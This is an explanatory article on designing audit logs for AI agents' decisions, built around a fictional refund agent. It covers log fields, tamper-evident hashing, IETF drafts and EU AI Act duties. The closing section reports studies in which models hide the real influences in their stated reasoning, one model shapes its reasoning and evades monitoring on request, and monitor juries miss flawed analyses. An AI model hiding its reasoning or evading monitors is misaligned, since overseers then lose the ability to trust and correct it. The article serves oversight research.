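# Publishing audit logs of AI agents' decisions

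## What a decision log is and who reads it

A decision log is a record with one entry for each decision an automated system makes. Companies have begun to let AI agents make these decisions. An AI agent is a program in which a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) picks the next step and carries it out through other software, such as looking up an order, paying a refund, sending an email or taking down a post. The operator is the organisation that runs the agent and usually its log. It can keep the log to itself or open it within minutes or days to its own staff, customers, auditors or everyone. An inspector is anyone who reads the log to check decisions.

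Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of events, as *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) notes. The requirement takes effect in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system. Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a given claim about an agent, and recording events is different from publishing them. An operator that opens its log to outsiders must therefore decide most of the log's design itself.

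### The refund agent

The example throughout is a fictional retailer whose refund agent makes 4,800 decisions a day, or 200 an hour. The agent approves claims up to $150 and passes larger ones to a person. Claims are spread evenly between $0 and $500, so in a normal hour it approves about 60 and passes on about 140. Then someone installs a faulty policy update, and the agent starts refusing 20 claims an hour that it should approve. Over a full day, it wrongly refuses 480 customers.

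Although the retailer is invented, approving refunds is a real use for AI agents. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives refund approval as an example of a decision that suits an agent, because it involves judgment and exceptions. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business has added such agents to its customer-service product. In a forum post, *What guardrails are truly essential for safe autonomous refunds up to $200*, a developer describes plans for an agent with a similar dollar limit. It would pay refunds of up to about $200 without manual approval and issue a receipt for each action so that others can audit it.

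### What counts as a decision

In a decision log, an automated decision is a choice between outcomes that a system makes and puts into effect without a person choosing first. Refusing a claim is a decision, and so is passing it to a person. This matters because a retailer that logged only the refunds it paid would have no entry for any of the 480 wrong refusals.

A decision can also involve several steps, which belong in one log entry. To refuse a claim, the agent may query the order database, read the returns policy and look up a courier's tracking page. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) uses the term "decision path" for the chain of prompts, retrieved documents, tool calls and policy checks that leads to an action. Ordinary software tracing instead reconstructs the route a request took from one program to another.

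It is harder to tell whether a decision is the agent's when a person makes the final choice. TechTarget, a trade publication, discusses recruiters who choose among candidates using interview summaries and scores that software wrote. These recruiters may never have seen the interviews themselves. The same can happen with the retailer's 140 larger claims an hour. If the employee reads only the agent's summary of a claim, a log entry that reads "passed to a person" omits much of the agent's influence, so it would be wise for the operator to also keep what the employee saw.

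### Debugging logs, registers and totals

A decision log differs from the logs that software teams already keep. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists what detailed telemetry from an agent contains, including prompts, running costs, response times, command outputs, test results and stack traces (printouts of where a program was when it failed). Developers need all this to find out why a run went wrong, but a customer whose claim was refused needs almost none of it and may not find the rule that the agent applied to her.

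Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, draws the sharpest distinction between debugging logs and audit records. A debugging log is free text, or close to it, and contains whatever the programmer chose to write out, with no guarantee that it is complete or unaltered. An audit record has the same fields every time. The system produces one for every decision, later changes to it are detectable, and an investigator who has only some of the records can still set bounds on what happened. According to Tallam, most companies label part of their debugging log "compliance", which adds none of these properties. The distinction is sound, but producing a record for every decision is a design goal, and it holds only for decisions that pass through the component that writes the records. Tallam tested the core of such a system, not a live deployment.

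The content also differs. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) states that conventional telemetry covers which resources a program used, while records of an agent must also cover why it acted and whether it had permission to. A decision log is such a record. A company can derive it from the same events as its debugging log if both logs use the same identifier for the same decision.

A register of AI systems is easier to tell apart from a decision log, since it has one line per system. The retailer's line might give the refund agent's purpose, its owner and the $150 limit, and all of it could stay accurate while the agent wrongly refused 20 claims an hour. Zhao and colleagues make the general point that finding out what an agent did requires a record of its run, because its configuration can show only what it could do. In their constructed example, an agent's list of permitted tools shows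 that it may email any address in the world, but not which addresses it has emailed.

Periodic reports do describe what happened, but they add it up. In a 30-day month the retailer's agent would normally approve 43,200 claims. If the fault lasted one day, the monthly report would show 42,720. That is a dip of about 1%, which hardly anyone would look into, and the report could not name one of the customers behind it. (Records of single decisions do exist in public on a large scale, in the European Union's database of content-moderation decisions.)

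### Four kinds of reader

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) borrows the political scientist Mark Bovens's idea that accountability needs a forum, meaning somebody who can question an actor, judge the answer and require a correction. A log provides evidence for such a forum but cannot replace it. Publishers therefore need to identify a log's readers and what they want to know before choosing a format.

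The operator's own staff want to know whether the agent is doing what they intended and, if not, when the problem began. At the retailer, a support manager would look for a jump in refusals. A developer would then want the policy version (the exact text or code of the rules) that was in force at the first bad refusal.

The customer wants to know only why her claim was refused and who can change that decision. She needs one log entry, in words she can follow, with a reference number she can quote to whoever reviews the decision. Shi and DiFranzo extend this need to people who never dealt with the agent, such as a second traveller on a booking it cancelled. These people may need to know only what action concerned them, what authority the agent had to take it, which organisation is responsible and how to have it corrected.

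An outside auditor or regulator asks whether every decision in a given period, such as March, followed the policy then in force, and whether the record is complete. Zhao and colleagues advise auditors to agree with the operator, before opening any records, on what would count as a yes or a no. They also want auditors to be free to answer that the records are insufficient to decide, and to name the missing record.

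Members of the public, including journalists, researchers and businesses thinking of buying the same product, will read the log to check whether the company's statements about its agent are true and whether the agent treats some people worse than others. Fraudsters will read it too, with the $150 limit in mind.

One document will not serve all of these people. A full trace may expose private data, and a short summary may leave out what a customer needs to dispute the outcome. Shi and DiFranzo recommend a separate view for each role, all tied to the same identifier and source record.

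They also found signs that builders have so far written mainly for themselves. Of 63 public documents about agents, mostly research papers, 37 clearly showed traces of the agent's activity, and just one clearly showed a way for an affected person to challenge an action. The gap is very wide, although a single coder made these judgments on documents picked for their technical detail, and companies may describe complaint procedures elsewhere.

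### One entry, six steps

Suppose the faulty update goes live at 14:00. At 14:05 a customer claims $90 for a lamp that arrived broken.

1. **Decide.** The agent should approve the claim. Under the faulty policy it refuses.
2. **Record.** Software around the agent writes an entry with the time, the amount, the outcome and the other fields that the next section sets out. If claims have come in steadily since midnight, this is the day's entry number 2,817.
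3. **Seal.** The log software computes a hash of the entry together with the hash of the entry before it. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, which changes if the data change. The widely used function SHA-256, for instance, turns "hello" into a string that begins 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. Anyone who later edits entry 2,817 will leave it out of step with every hash that follows, and if an outside party holds a copy of a later hash, the operator cannot quietly recompute the whole chain either.
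4. **Publish.** The retailer releases the new entries, perhaps within the hour or perhaps the next morning, in whatever version each group of readers may see.
5. **Inspect.** A support manager notices that refusals have jumped since 14:00, or the customer looks up her own claim and objects.
6. **Correct.** The retailer pays the $90, restores the earlier policy and adds a new entry that refers back to number 2,817. The old entry stays as it was. Tallam makes this a rule: nobody edits a sealed record, and every correction is a later record that points to the original.

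An operator may have good reasons to delay publishing an entry, but it has few reasons to delay sealing it, because someone can change an unsealed entry without leaving a trace. Sealing preserves an entry as written, including any errors, such as a wrong amount the software recorded at step 2.

### Why check afterwards

Alternatively, a person could approve each decision before it takes effect. The retailer already does this for the 140 larger claims an hour. If its staff also reviewed the remaining 60, at two minutes each, it would need two more people on duty day and night, and the agent would no longer decide any claims. Prior approval is even harder when an agent takes dozens of steps on one task.

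Users' behavior fits this. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which by default asks its user to approve each action. Newer users let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns against 5%. They had moved from approving each action to watching the agent work. These programmers could watch on their own screens, but nobody at the retailer watches its refund agent work, so the retailer needs a record to read later.

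Approval can also become superficial when constant requests tire people, as Shi and DiFranzo warn. Zhao and colleagues add that a logged click on "approve" doesn't show what the person understood. They would rather have a person approve a defined batch of actions in advance, with limits that others can check afterwards. The $150 ceiling is a crude version of this idea.

Reading the log afterwards works only for decisions that someone can still correct. The retailer can correct most of the wrong refusals by paying late and apologising, though some customers will have left by then. Paying false claims would be worse. If the agent had paid 20 of them an hour, much of the money would be gone before anyone opened the log. Shi and DiFranzo count an issued refund among the actions that may call for compensation because no one can simply reverse them.

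Anthropic found that only 0.8% of 998,481 sampled tool calls, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The figure is less reassuring than it looks because Anthropic's own model classified the calls, and nearly half of them came from software engineering, where much of the work is easy to undo. An agent whose whole job is to send emails or place trades will have a far higher share of irreversible calls.

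Such actions have to be checked before the agent takes them. OpenAI advises builders to rate each tool an agent can use as low, medium or high risk, based on factors such as whether its effects are reversible and how much money is at stake, and to make the agent pause before using the risky ones. An operator that relies on the log instead will discover misdirected emails only after they have been sent, when the recipients may already have read them.

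## What each entry must record

An operator can best choose the fields of a log entry by starting from the statements that the log should back up. Companies make such statements about their agents in sales documents, answers to buyers and incident reports. "A person approves every external email" is the example that Zhao and colleagues use. No record can confirm or refute it as it stands, because it leaves open which emails it covers, in which months, and what counts as approval. They call a claim auditable once it specifies four things:

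- the policy that the actions must meet, and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, which an inspector must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them
- the decision rule, meaning what would count as a yes or a no

Zhao and colleagues adapted the list from ISAE 3000, a standard for accountants who check company statements other than past financial accounts. Before taking on such a job, an accountant asks whether suitable criteria exist and whether the evidence is obtainable. The email claim comes out of this treatment much narrower. It now covers only emails with attachments that the agent sent to outside addresses in March, and it tests them against version 3 of one policy, under which a single approval may cover a batch. (The case is a teaching example, and Zhao and colleagues have not tested the method.)

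Suppose the retailer's website promises that "our agent refunds every valid claim up to $150". In checkable form the promise might look like this:

| Element | The retailer's claim |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Returns terms on the website, edition of 1 January: refunds for faulty goods within 30 days of delivery |
| Actions and period | All claims of up to $150 that the agent decided from 1 to 31 March, about 44,640 |
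| Records and writers | Decision log (software around the agent); list of claims received (help-desk system); list of payments (payment processor) |
| Decision rule | One valid claim that the agent refused refutes the statement. Confirming it takes a correct entry for every claim on the help-desk list |

The retailer has to measure the agent against the terms it promised its customers, and each entry has to identify the internal rules the agent used, so that an inspector can compare the two. Suppose the faulty update cut the refund period in the agent's internal rules from 30 days to 14 days. From 14:00 those rules would be the policy in force and the agent would apply them correctly, so the statement "our agent follows the policy in force" would be true of all 480 wrong refusals.

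Some policies can't be checked from any set of recorded fields. Zhao and colleagues give the example of "discloses no identifying information", which requires somebody to read the message and judge. Similarly, the retailer's log can show that the agent answered a customer, but it can hardly show whether the agent was polite.

### The fields and the questions behind them

Each entry must record the time of the decision, so that an inspector can tell whether the decision falls within the period the claim covers and whether it came before or after a change of policy. Without the time, nobody can tell when the wrong refusals began. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), which proposes a standard format for agents' logs, requires a time with its offset from universal time and recommends precision to the millisecond. An inspector needs the offset to compare the log with the records of a payment processor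 in another time zone.

The agent's version and the model's version need separate fields, because the retailer can update its software and the model's supplier can replace the model independently of each other. If the log records only the agent's version, an inspector who sees behaviour shift on a day without a software release can't tell from the log whether the model changed. Sharif makes the agent's version mandatory and the model's optional, but both should be mandatory for an agent whose choices come from a language model.

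A tool definition describes to the model what a tool does and which values it takes. If someone changes the refund tool to expect cents instead of dollars, a refund of "90" becomes 90 cents, although the model and the policy have not changed. As Zhao and colleagues point out, an operator that wants to show that the deployed agent is the one it documented therefore also has to identify the tool definitions and controls, such as approval steps, in its records. The draft documentation templates from NIST, the American standards institute, do not yet help with this because they cover datasets and models and leave whole systems to future work. An entry can hold a hash of the definitions if the operator keeps the full text elsewhere.

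Each entry must record the policy version, because without it an inspector cannot tell which rules the decision should have followed. An identifier is enough, but the operator must keep the text of every version it has used, since "version 42" cannot be looked up once someone has overwritten the file.

Inputs are the information the agent had when it made its decision, such as the claim form, the delivery date and the courier's tracking page. Without them, an inspector can see that the agent refused the claim but cannot redo the decision, and the tracking page may have changed a week later. To protect privacy, Sharif forbids raw inputs in the log and uses hashes instead. An inspector can use a hash to confirm that a document produced later is the one the agent read, but cannot recover the document from the hash if every copy has been deleted. Sharif expects operators that need the originals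 to keep them in a separate system with its own access controls, linked to the log by the entry's identifier.

Each entry must record the action's effect-setting arguments, which is Zhao and colleagues' term for the values that determine what the action does in the world. For an email these include the recipient, and for a refund the payee and the amount. An entry that reads "refund issued" would look the same for $9 and $900. Sharif also keeps a tool's arguments only as a hash. An inspector with the payment processor's record could hash that payee and amount and check for a match, but she could not search the log for refunds above $150 or add up a day's payments. At least the internal version of a refund log should therefore record amounts in plain figures.

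Each entry must record who authorised the action and within what limits. In Zhao and colleagues' worked case, an agent sends an email with an attachment on 4 March, and its entry names a permission, g-5531. The firm's authorisation server, a separate system that issues permissions, shows that a user approved this permission three seconds earlier for the same recipient and file. Two days later the agent sends another attachment to a press address. This entry contains only a confirmation from the agent's own chat window, and the server has no matching permission. Somebody may well have clicked "OK", but the firm's policy requires a permission from the server, and the only evidence of the click comes from the agent's side. The retailer's agent works under a standing authority, so its entries should name the document that sets the $150 limit and the manager who signed it.

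Human involvement is separate from authorisation, because a person may overrule a decision that the agent was authorised to make. Sharif's optional field for this holds a role or pseudonym for the person, the reason, and the action the agent would otherwise have taken. The last item is the most useful, because without it nobody can count how often staff overrule the agent or in which direction. For decisions that the agent hands over, Sharif adds the reason, the recipient and optionally a hash of the material the recipient received. At the retailer, that hash would help establish what an employee saw of a larger claim.

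The outcome is what happened as a result of the decision. An approved refund can still fail because the customer's card has expired, and without a recorded outcome it would appear to have been paid. An operator using a ready-made format should check how it defines its terms. Sharif allows five outcomes: success, failure, timeout, denied and escalated. "Denied" means that a policy or permission check blocked the agent. If the agent itself turns down a customer, the entry would most naturally be a "reject" decision with the outcome "success", because the agent did what it set out to do. A support manager who searched for "denied" could therefore miss all 480 wrong refusals. Sharif's nine reason codes for denials, such as a revoked agent or a stale timestamp, also concern the agent's permissions, so the retailer would have to write its own codes for refund claims.

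A correlation identifier is a shared number that lets an inspector match entries about the same event in different records. Several customers may claim for the same model of $49.99 kettle in one afternoon, and an inspector could not match each payment to its claim by time and amount alone. Zhao and colleagues include an email whose entry has neither a correlation identifier nor a permission. The firm lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration, so nobody can establish whether the email broke the policy.

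The entry should also name the software that wrote it, because a record's reliability depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it. Sharif requires this field whenever something other than the agent writes the entry, and interprets a missing field to mean that the agent wrote the entry itself.

### Decisions that leave no action behind

Most audit software writes a record when an action occurs. Bradley B (2026) argues in *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* that this is the wrong point at which to record, because a permitted action that never occurs leaves no record. B proposes that the system write an entry for every decision to allow or refuse an action, even if no action follows, and protect both kinds of entry equally.

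Besides wrong refusals, a log of actions misses approvals that expire. The agent might approve a refund on condition that the customer returns a lamp within ten days. If she doesn't, the approval lapses, and a log of payments won't show that it existed. A log of actions also misses permissions that nobody uses. If a manager allows the agent to reissue lost gift cards and nobody asks for one for three months, an inspector who wants to know what the agent could have done in that time needs an entry for the permission itself.

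B generalizes this into a rule that the log must record the start of every state a reader may need to reason about, including waiting. The retailer's agent passes on 3,360 claims a day. If the log recorded a claim only when an employee finished with it, a claim lost in the queue would look the same as one that nobody had made. When the log also records the start of the wait, the lack of a later entry amounts to a statement by a named party that the claim is still waiting.

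The rule does not show whether anyone is working on the claim. B concedes that a party that makes a truthful entry and then does nothing looks the same in the log as one that is working. B rejects repeated "still waiting" entries as a remedy, because a missing one could mean either that the employee settled the claim and the final entry was lost, or that the queue software crashed. A separate mechanism should monitor whether the software is running.

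A deadline helps if the operator states in advance how it calculated the deadline. An inspector cannot test "Answer due by Friday at 17:00", but given "four times the expected handling time, which is four working hours", she can judge the rule before any claim arrives and then check each case against it. A deadline that is too short would make normal operation look like repeated violations. B reports a measurement from an IETF mailing list in which such a deadline cut off roughly three quarters of long-running work.

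A recorded refusal also does not prove that the action was stopped if the agent can bypass the component that decides. B calls such a set-up "advisory". At the retailer, an entry marked "refused" shows that no refund went out only if the payment software requires that component's approval for every instruction. Proving that a decision came before its effect takes further evidence.

The argument for recording decisions is logically sound. However, B's claim that very few systems keep records of their refusals is based on experience and discussion among developers rather than a survey, so the size of the problem is uncertain. Zhao's email case shows that a good log of actions is still useful, because the auditor compares the agent's entries with the mail gateway's record of outgoing mail.

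Recording the decision may also require more than one entry per event. For high-risk systems, Sharif asks for one record before any payment, with the decision to allow it, and another afterwards with the result, linked by an identifier. The refund agent would write 60 extra entries in a normal hour, a small burden that makes it possible to find an approved refund the customer never received.

### The IETF drafts

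The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has received several proposals for agents' audit records. All are Internet-Drafts, which anyone may submit and which expire after six months. The IETF says to cite them only as work in progress, so a vendor that advertises compliance with one is promising to follow a text that may change or expire.

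*Agent Audit Trail*, the most detailed of the formats, has twelve mandatory fields. Raza Sharif of the firm CyberSecAI submitted it as an individual in March 2026 and revised it on 19 August. Bradley B's draft, dated 13 August, is also an individual submission, from the firm 11 AI Blockchain Developments. B has disclosed an intellectual-property claim on part of the draft and offers royalty-free terms.

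Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, take a broader view. Mirja Kühlewind works at Ericsson and Henk Birkholz at the research institute Fraunhofer SIT, and their revision of 7 September is also an individual draft. They want the user's software, the agent and each outside service to record their own part of an event. The records come in four types:

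- interaction records, for conversations with users or other agents
- action records, for what the agent did to other systems
- delegation records, for authority that one party hands to another
- authorisation transition records, for every change in what the agent may do

All four record types share a correlation identifier. An auditor can read the transition records in sequence to reconstruct what the agent was allowed to do at any moment, so these records cover expired and unused permissions. A refused refund, however, would most naturally go in an interaction record, as part of the conversation with the customer.

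The draft agent identity management system, known as AIMS, has the strongest standing. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), from Defakto Security, Amazon's cloud business, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta, set it out in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*. The IETF's working group on workload identity, WIMSE, has since adopted the text and replaced it with its own draft. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on the document, which is still some way from being a standard. It mainly covers how agents prove who they are, with one short part on audit records.

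The IETF does not yet have a working group devoted to auditing. In May, Kühlewind, Birkholz and Microsoft's Pam Dingle requested a session to form one (Kühlewind, 2026, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*). The group was to define common models for audit records and a way to carry shared identifiers between systems. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, according to the history on Kühlewind's request page. B's August draft still refers to the group as proposed, and the September revision of the architecture lists the same tasks as potential work.

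The drafts differ most on the fields needed to settle a refund dispute. The second column below describes Kühlewind and Birkholz's sample action record, whose field names they call placeholders.

| Field | Sharif | Kühlewind and Birkholz, sample action record | Kasselman and colleagues, minimum fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Mandatory | Yes | Yes |
| Agent | Identifier and version mandatory | Identifier | Identifier |
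| Model version | Optional | No | No |
| Tool definitions | Version optional | No | No |
| Policy version | Optional | No | No |
| Inputs | Hash, optional | Link to the conversation | No |
| Action | Mandatory | Target and operation | Tool or resource, and action requested |
| Arguments | Hash only | No | No |
| Authorisation | Trust level mandatory | Scope, expiry and chain of delegation | Decision, and on whose behalf |
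| Human involvement | Optional | In other record types | No separate field |
| Outcome | Mandatory | No | Later remedies and withdrawals of permission |
| Correlation identifier | Session and previous record | Trace and previous event | Yes |

The seven minimum items of AIMS also include the security or risk state that influenced the decision. Zhao and colleagues, working from the version the working group adopted in September, criticise the minimum for omitting the action's arguments. They note that OWASP, a non-profit body for software security, asks developers to log them. Under the AIMS minimum, the agent's emails to the firm's lawyer and to the press could produce the same entry apart from time and identifiers. AIMS tells operators to keep versioned policies that others can review, but each operator chooses the form of its policy, and the minimum has no field for the policy.

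These gaps are partly due to the draft's purpose. A security team that suspects a stolen password needs to know which agent reached which system, and the AIMS fields cover that well. The retailer could start from Sharif's format, make the optional model and policy versions mandatory, and add plain amounts and reason codes of its own. Sharif's optional fields include a hash of the model's stated reasoning, but how far anyone can rely on that reasoning is a separate problem.

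### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events that help people identify when the system may become dangerous or has changed substantially, monitor it after sale, and monitor it in use. The law lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Under the same article, those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

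Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the automatically generated logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. If a company buys an agent and the logs are on the vendor's servers, the contract should state who keeps them, because each party's duty covers only the logs it controls.

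According to Zhao and colleagues, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. An amending regulation of July 2026 set these dates. Annex III does not list deciding refunds, so the retailer's agent most likely falls outside these articles. A company whose agent screens job applicants would fall under them.

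The six-month minimum leaves little time for an audit. If the retailer kept its log only that long, it could delete the entries for a fault on 12 March from 12 September, and an auditor who came in January would find none of them. Sharif recommends keeping logs for high-risk systems for twelve months to allow time for audits and investigations, and that seems sensible for the retailer too.

Sharif's account of the law needs checking before anyone relies on it. The August revision still gives August 2026 as the start date for the duties, and it places the six-month minimum in Article 12. It also describes the forthcoming standard ISO/IEC 24970 as covering life-cycle processes, but the standard's title is "AI system logging". That standard reached its final draft stage on 28 August 2026, and a European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, is awaiting approval. The two standards may eventually give operators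 the detail that Article 12 lacks.

### One refused refund in full

The customer with the broken lamp received it on 20 February and claimed $90 on 12 March, 20 days later. Her complete entry, in the internal version, could look like this:

| Field | Entry 2,817 |
|---|---|
| Time | 12 March 2026, 14:05:09 UTC |
| Agent and model version | Refund agent 3.2.0; model release of 3 February |
| Tool definitions | Set of five tools, hash beginning 7c1e |
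| Policy version | Refund rules 42 |
| Inputs | Delivered 20 February; ground "arrived broken"; hash of the claim form and photograph |
| Decision and arguments | Refuse a refund of $90.00 to the card used for the order |
| Reason code | Outside refund period |
| Authorisation | Standing authority for claims up to $150, signed by the head of customer service on 2 January |
| Human involvement | None |
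| Outcome | Claim closed as refused; no payment instruction |
| Correlation identifier | C-90417, also on the help-desk ticket |
| Written by | Refund gateway, a program separate from the agent |

With this entry and the text of the rules, an inspector can redo the decision in a minute. The agent applied version 42 correctly, since it allows 14 days, but the refusal was wrong because version 41 and the terms on the website allow 30. The update introduced the error, and the retailer can find the other affected customers by searching for refusals under version 42 with the same reason code.

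If the policy version is missing, an inspector who sees a refusal for lateness 20 days after delivery can't tell from the rest of the entry whether the agent misapplied a 30-day rule or correctly applied a 14-day rule. The retailer has to investigate the model in the first case, while in the second someone has to restore the old text. The entry's timestamp would help if the whole system switched rules at 14:00, but companies often update one server at a time, so old and new rules run side by side for a while.

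Now suppose the entry also lacks the amount and records only that the agent refused a refund. The inspector can no longer tell whether the agent stayed within its authority, because it should have approved a $90 claim and passed a $400 claim to a person. She also cannot work out what the retailer owes. If the refused claims were spread evenly up to $150, the day's 480 refusals would total about $36,000, but that estimate does not give the sum due to any one customer. The retailer's own staff could look up the order under C-90417, but an outside auditor with only the log could not. A log limited to the AIMS minimum would omit both of the fields missing here.

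## Recording the agent's stated reasoning

Entry 2,817 lists "outside refund period" as the reason for refusing the customer a $90 refund. A "reason" in a log can mean four different things, and the retailer can verify some of them far better than others.

### Four things called "the reason"

The rule that fired is the line of the policy that produced the outcome, here the 14-day limit in version 42. If ordinary code compares the delivery date with the limit, an inspector can repeat the comparison and get the same result. Often, though, the model reads the rules as text and picks a reason code from a list. The reason code is then the model's own three-word account of its decision. The inspector can check that this account fits the dates, but not that the model used the dates to decide.

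The evidence retrieved is what the agent fetched before deciding, such as the delivery record. The order database can show that it sent the record to the agent, but not that the record affected the decision.

The stated reasoning is the text in which the model worked through the problem before it acted. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and leading models now write one before they answer. Software around the agent can confirm that the model wrote the text and when. That does not show whether the text is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its decision.

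A model may generate an explanation afterwards, for example when a customer asks the next day why she got no refund. This explanation comes from a new run, perhaps of a newer model given only the log entry. The log can confirm what the retailer told her, which matters in a dispute, but the explanation may be no better than an informed guess about the original decision.

### Experiments with planted hints

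To test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, for example that a professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor.

The best-known study of this kind, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), used six types of hint. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The unfaithful texts were longer than the faithful ones, so an inspector shouldn't take a long, careful-looking text as a sign of faithfulness.

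Both models are now old. Young repeated the design with 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so some newer models do much better than the two from 2025. The rate also varied with the hint. It was 53.9% when models followed an expert's opinion, but only 35.5% when they stuck with a supposed earlier answer of their own. The exact figures are uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

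Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, then compared the reasoning with the answer that the user sees. In 10,506 cases where a model followed a misleading hint, the split was as follows:

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| In both texts | 32.4% |
| In neither | 11.8% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the model that acknowledged hints most often in the earlier test, mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its visible answer in 92.5% of cases. A retailer that logs only the agent's message to the customer would lose most such mentions. However, Young counted keywords, and words like "source" or "pattern" can appear in a long text for other reasons, so the 55.4% may be too high.

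*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard questions without any hints, though less of it in models trained to reason at length. This partly answers the objection that planted hints are artificial.

### Influences that arrive through tools

A refund agent gets much of its information from databases and help-desk tickets, but most hint experiments leave out such sources. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested this case on 15 open-weight models. They asked each model for its views on matters such as a county vote on resettling refugees, and gave it information about the user's own leanings. They put the same words either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. They also varied the form of the information, from a plain summary of the user's preference to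 raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it.

To count, the reasoning had to state the decision to tailor the answer to the user, not just mention the user's preference. All 15 models did this less often when the preference came through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points, and also less often when it came as raw material.

For an inspector, the more useful number is how often a model follows an influence without saying so:

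silent adoption = share of answers that follow the influence × (1 − share of those where the reasoning states it)

If half the answers follow the preference and the agent acknowledges this in its reasoning for 60% of those, the rate of silent adoption is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20% of all cases. Gema and colleagues found that this rate was higher for tool results in every model, by 3 to 21 percentage points.

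Telling the model to name its sources narrowed the gap between the two channels in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because the model became less open about the user's message, which doesn't help people reading the log.

The experiment used opinion questions and tool calls that the researchers had written in advance, so nobody knows the rate for refunds. But suppose the lamp customer's ticket carries a note from an employee, "third claim this year". The agent reads the ticket through a tool, and its reasoning might never mention the note.

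### What developers now report

Newer models can be harder to read than older ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a decline in monitorability, meaning how well a reader or a second model can tell from the available text what the model did. Astra's reasoning revealed less than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths. The decline occurred mainly because Astra wrote shorter texts and more often wrote nothing, or almost nothing.

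OpenAI's testers shifted Astra's answers to one set of health questions by changing its input, and its reasoning contained an "independent-looking rationale" instead of the real influence. Astra's final answers to the same questions mentioned the influence more often than its predecessor's did, so an operator has reason to keep both the reasoning and the final answers.

OpenAI also measured how well models can shape their reasoning on request, for instance by avoiding certain words. Among reasoning texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens (word fragments), Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. When asked to think about something else while answering a history question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly. It also sometimes succeeded in evading monitoring when instructed to. These results don't show that Astra disguises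 its reasoning in ordinary work, but they do show that a model's written reasoning can have little to do with its correct answer.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) compares what three developers disclose. Google DeepMind calls its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than past models, though still legible. Anthropic keeps finding unfaithful reasoning in its own tests, with some improvement in its more powerful models. No developer reports all five indicators that Davies and Bearman ask for, and the companies measure them so differently that a buyer can't use them to rank the models. Nearly all the figures come from the developers themselves.

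### Why log it anyway

Only the stated reasoning field can record how the agent split up its task, which plans it considered and dropped, and how it interpreted a document it had retrieved. Nobody can recover these later, because rerunning the model will produce different text. In OpenAI's tests, monitors given the reasoning did substantially better than monitors given only actions and answers. Davies and Bearman also cite OpenAI's statement that such monitoring, had it been running, would probably have caught the agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, though OpenAI was judging its own tool after the fact.

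The evidence supports using the model's stated reasoning to identify possible influences on a decision, but not to rule them out. If the model writes that it refused because of the employee's note, the inspector has a lead and can rerun the claim without the note. If the model doesn't mention the note, she has learned very little about whether it affected the decision.

Access to the text doesn't guarantee that a reader will judge it correctly, either. At 4,800 decisions a day, the retailer would probably have another model read it. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a jury of three models a piece of code, another model's reasoning about security flaws in it, that model's answer and the reference answer. Across three tested models, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. For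 one model, the jury scored 42%, below the 53% it would have scored by always choosing the most common label. Refund claims are simpler than security flaws, so a jury may judge them better, but the retailer should test this on claims its staff have already judged.

### Pressure on the text

Davies and Bearman warn that if a developer penalises a model for what it writes in its chain of thought, the model may learn to leave it out without changing its behaviour. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra, but Astra's control over its reasoning still grew during training, so avoiding such penalties may not be enough to keep the stated reasoning reliable.

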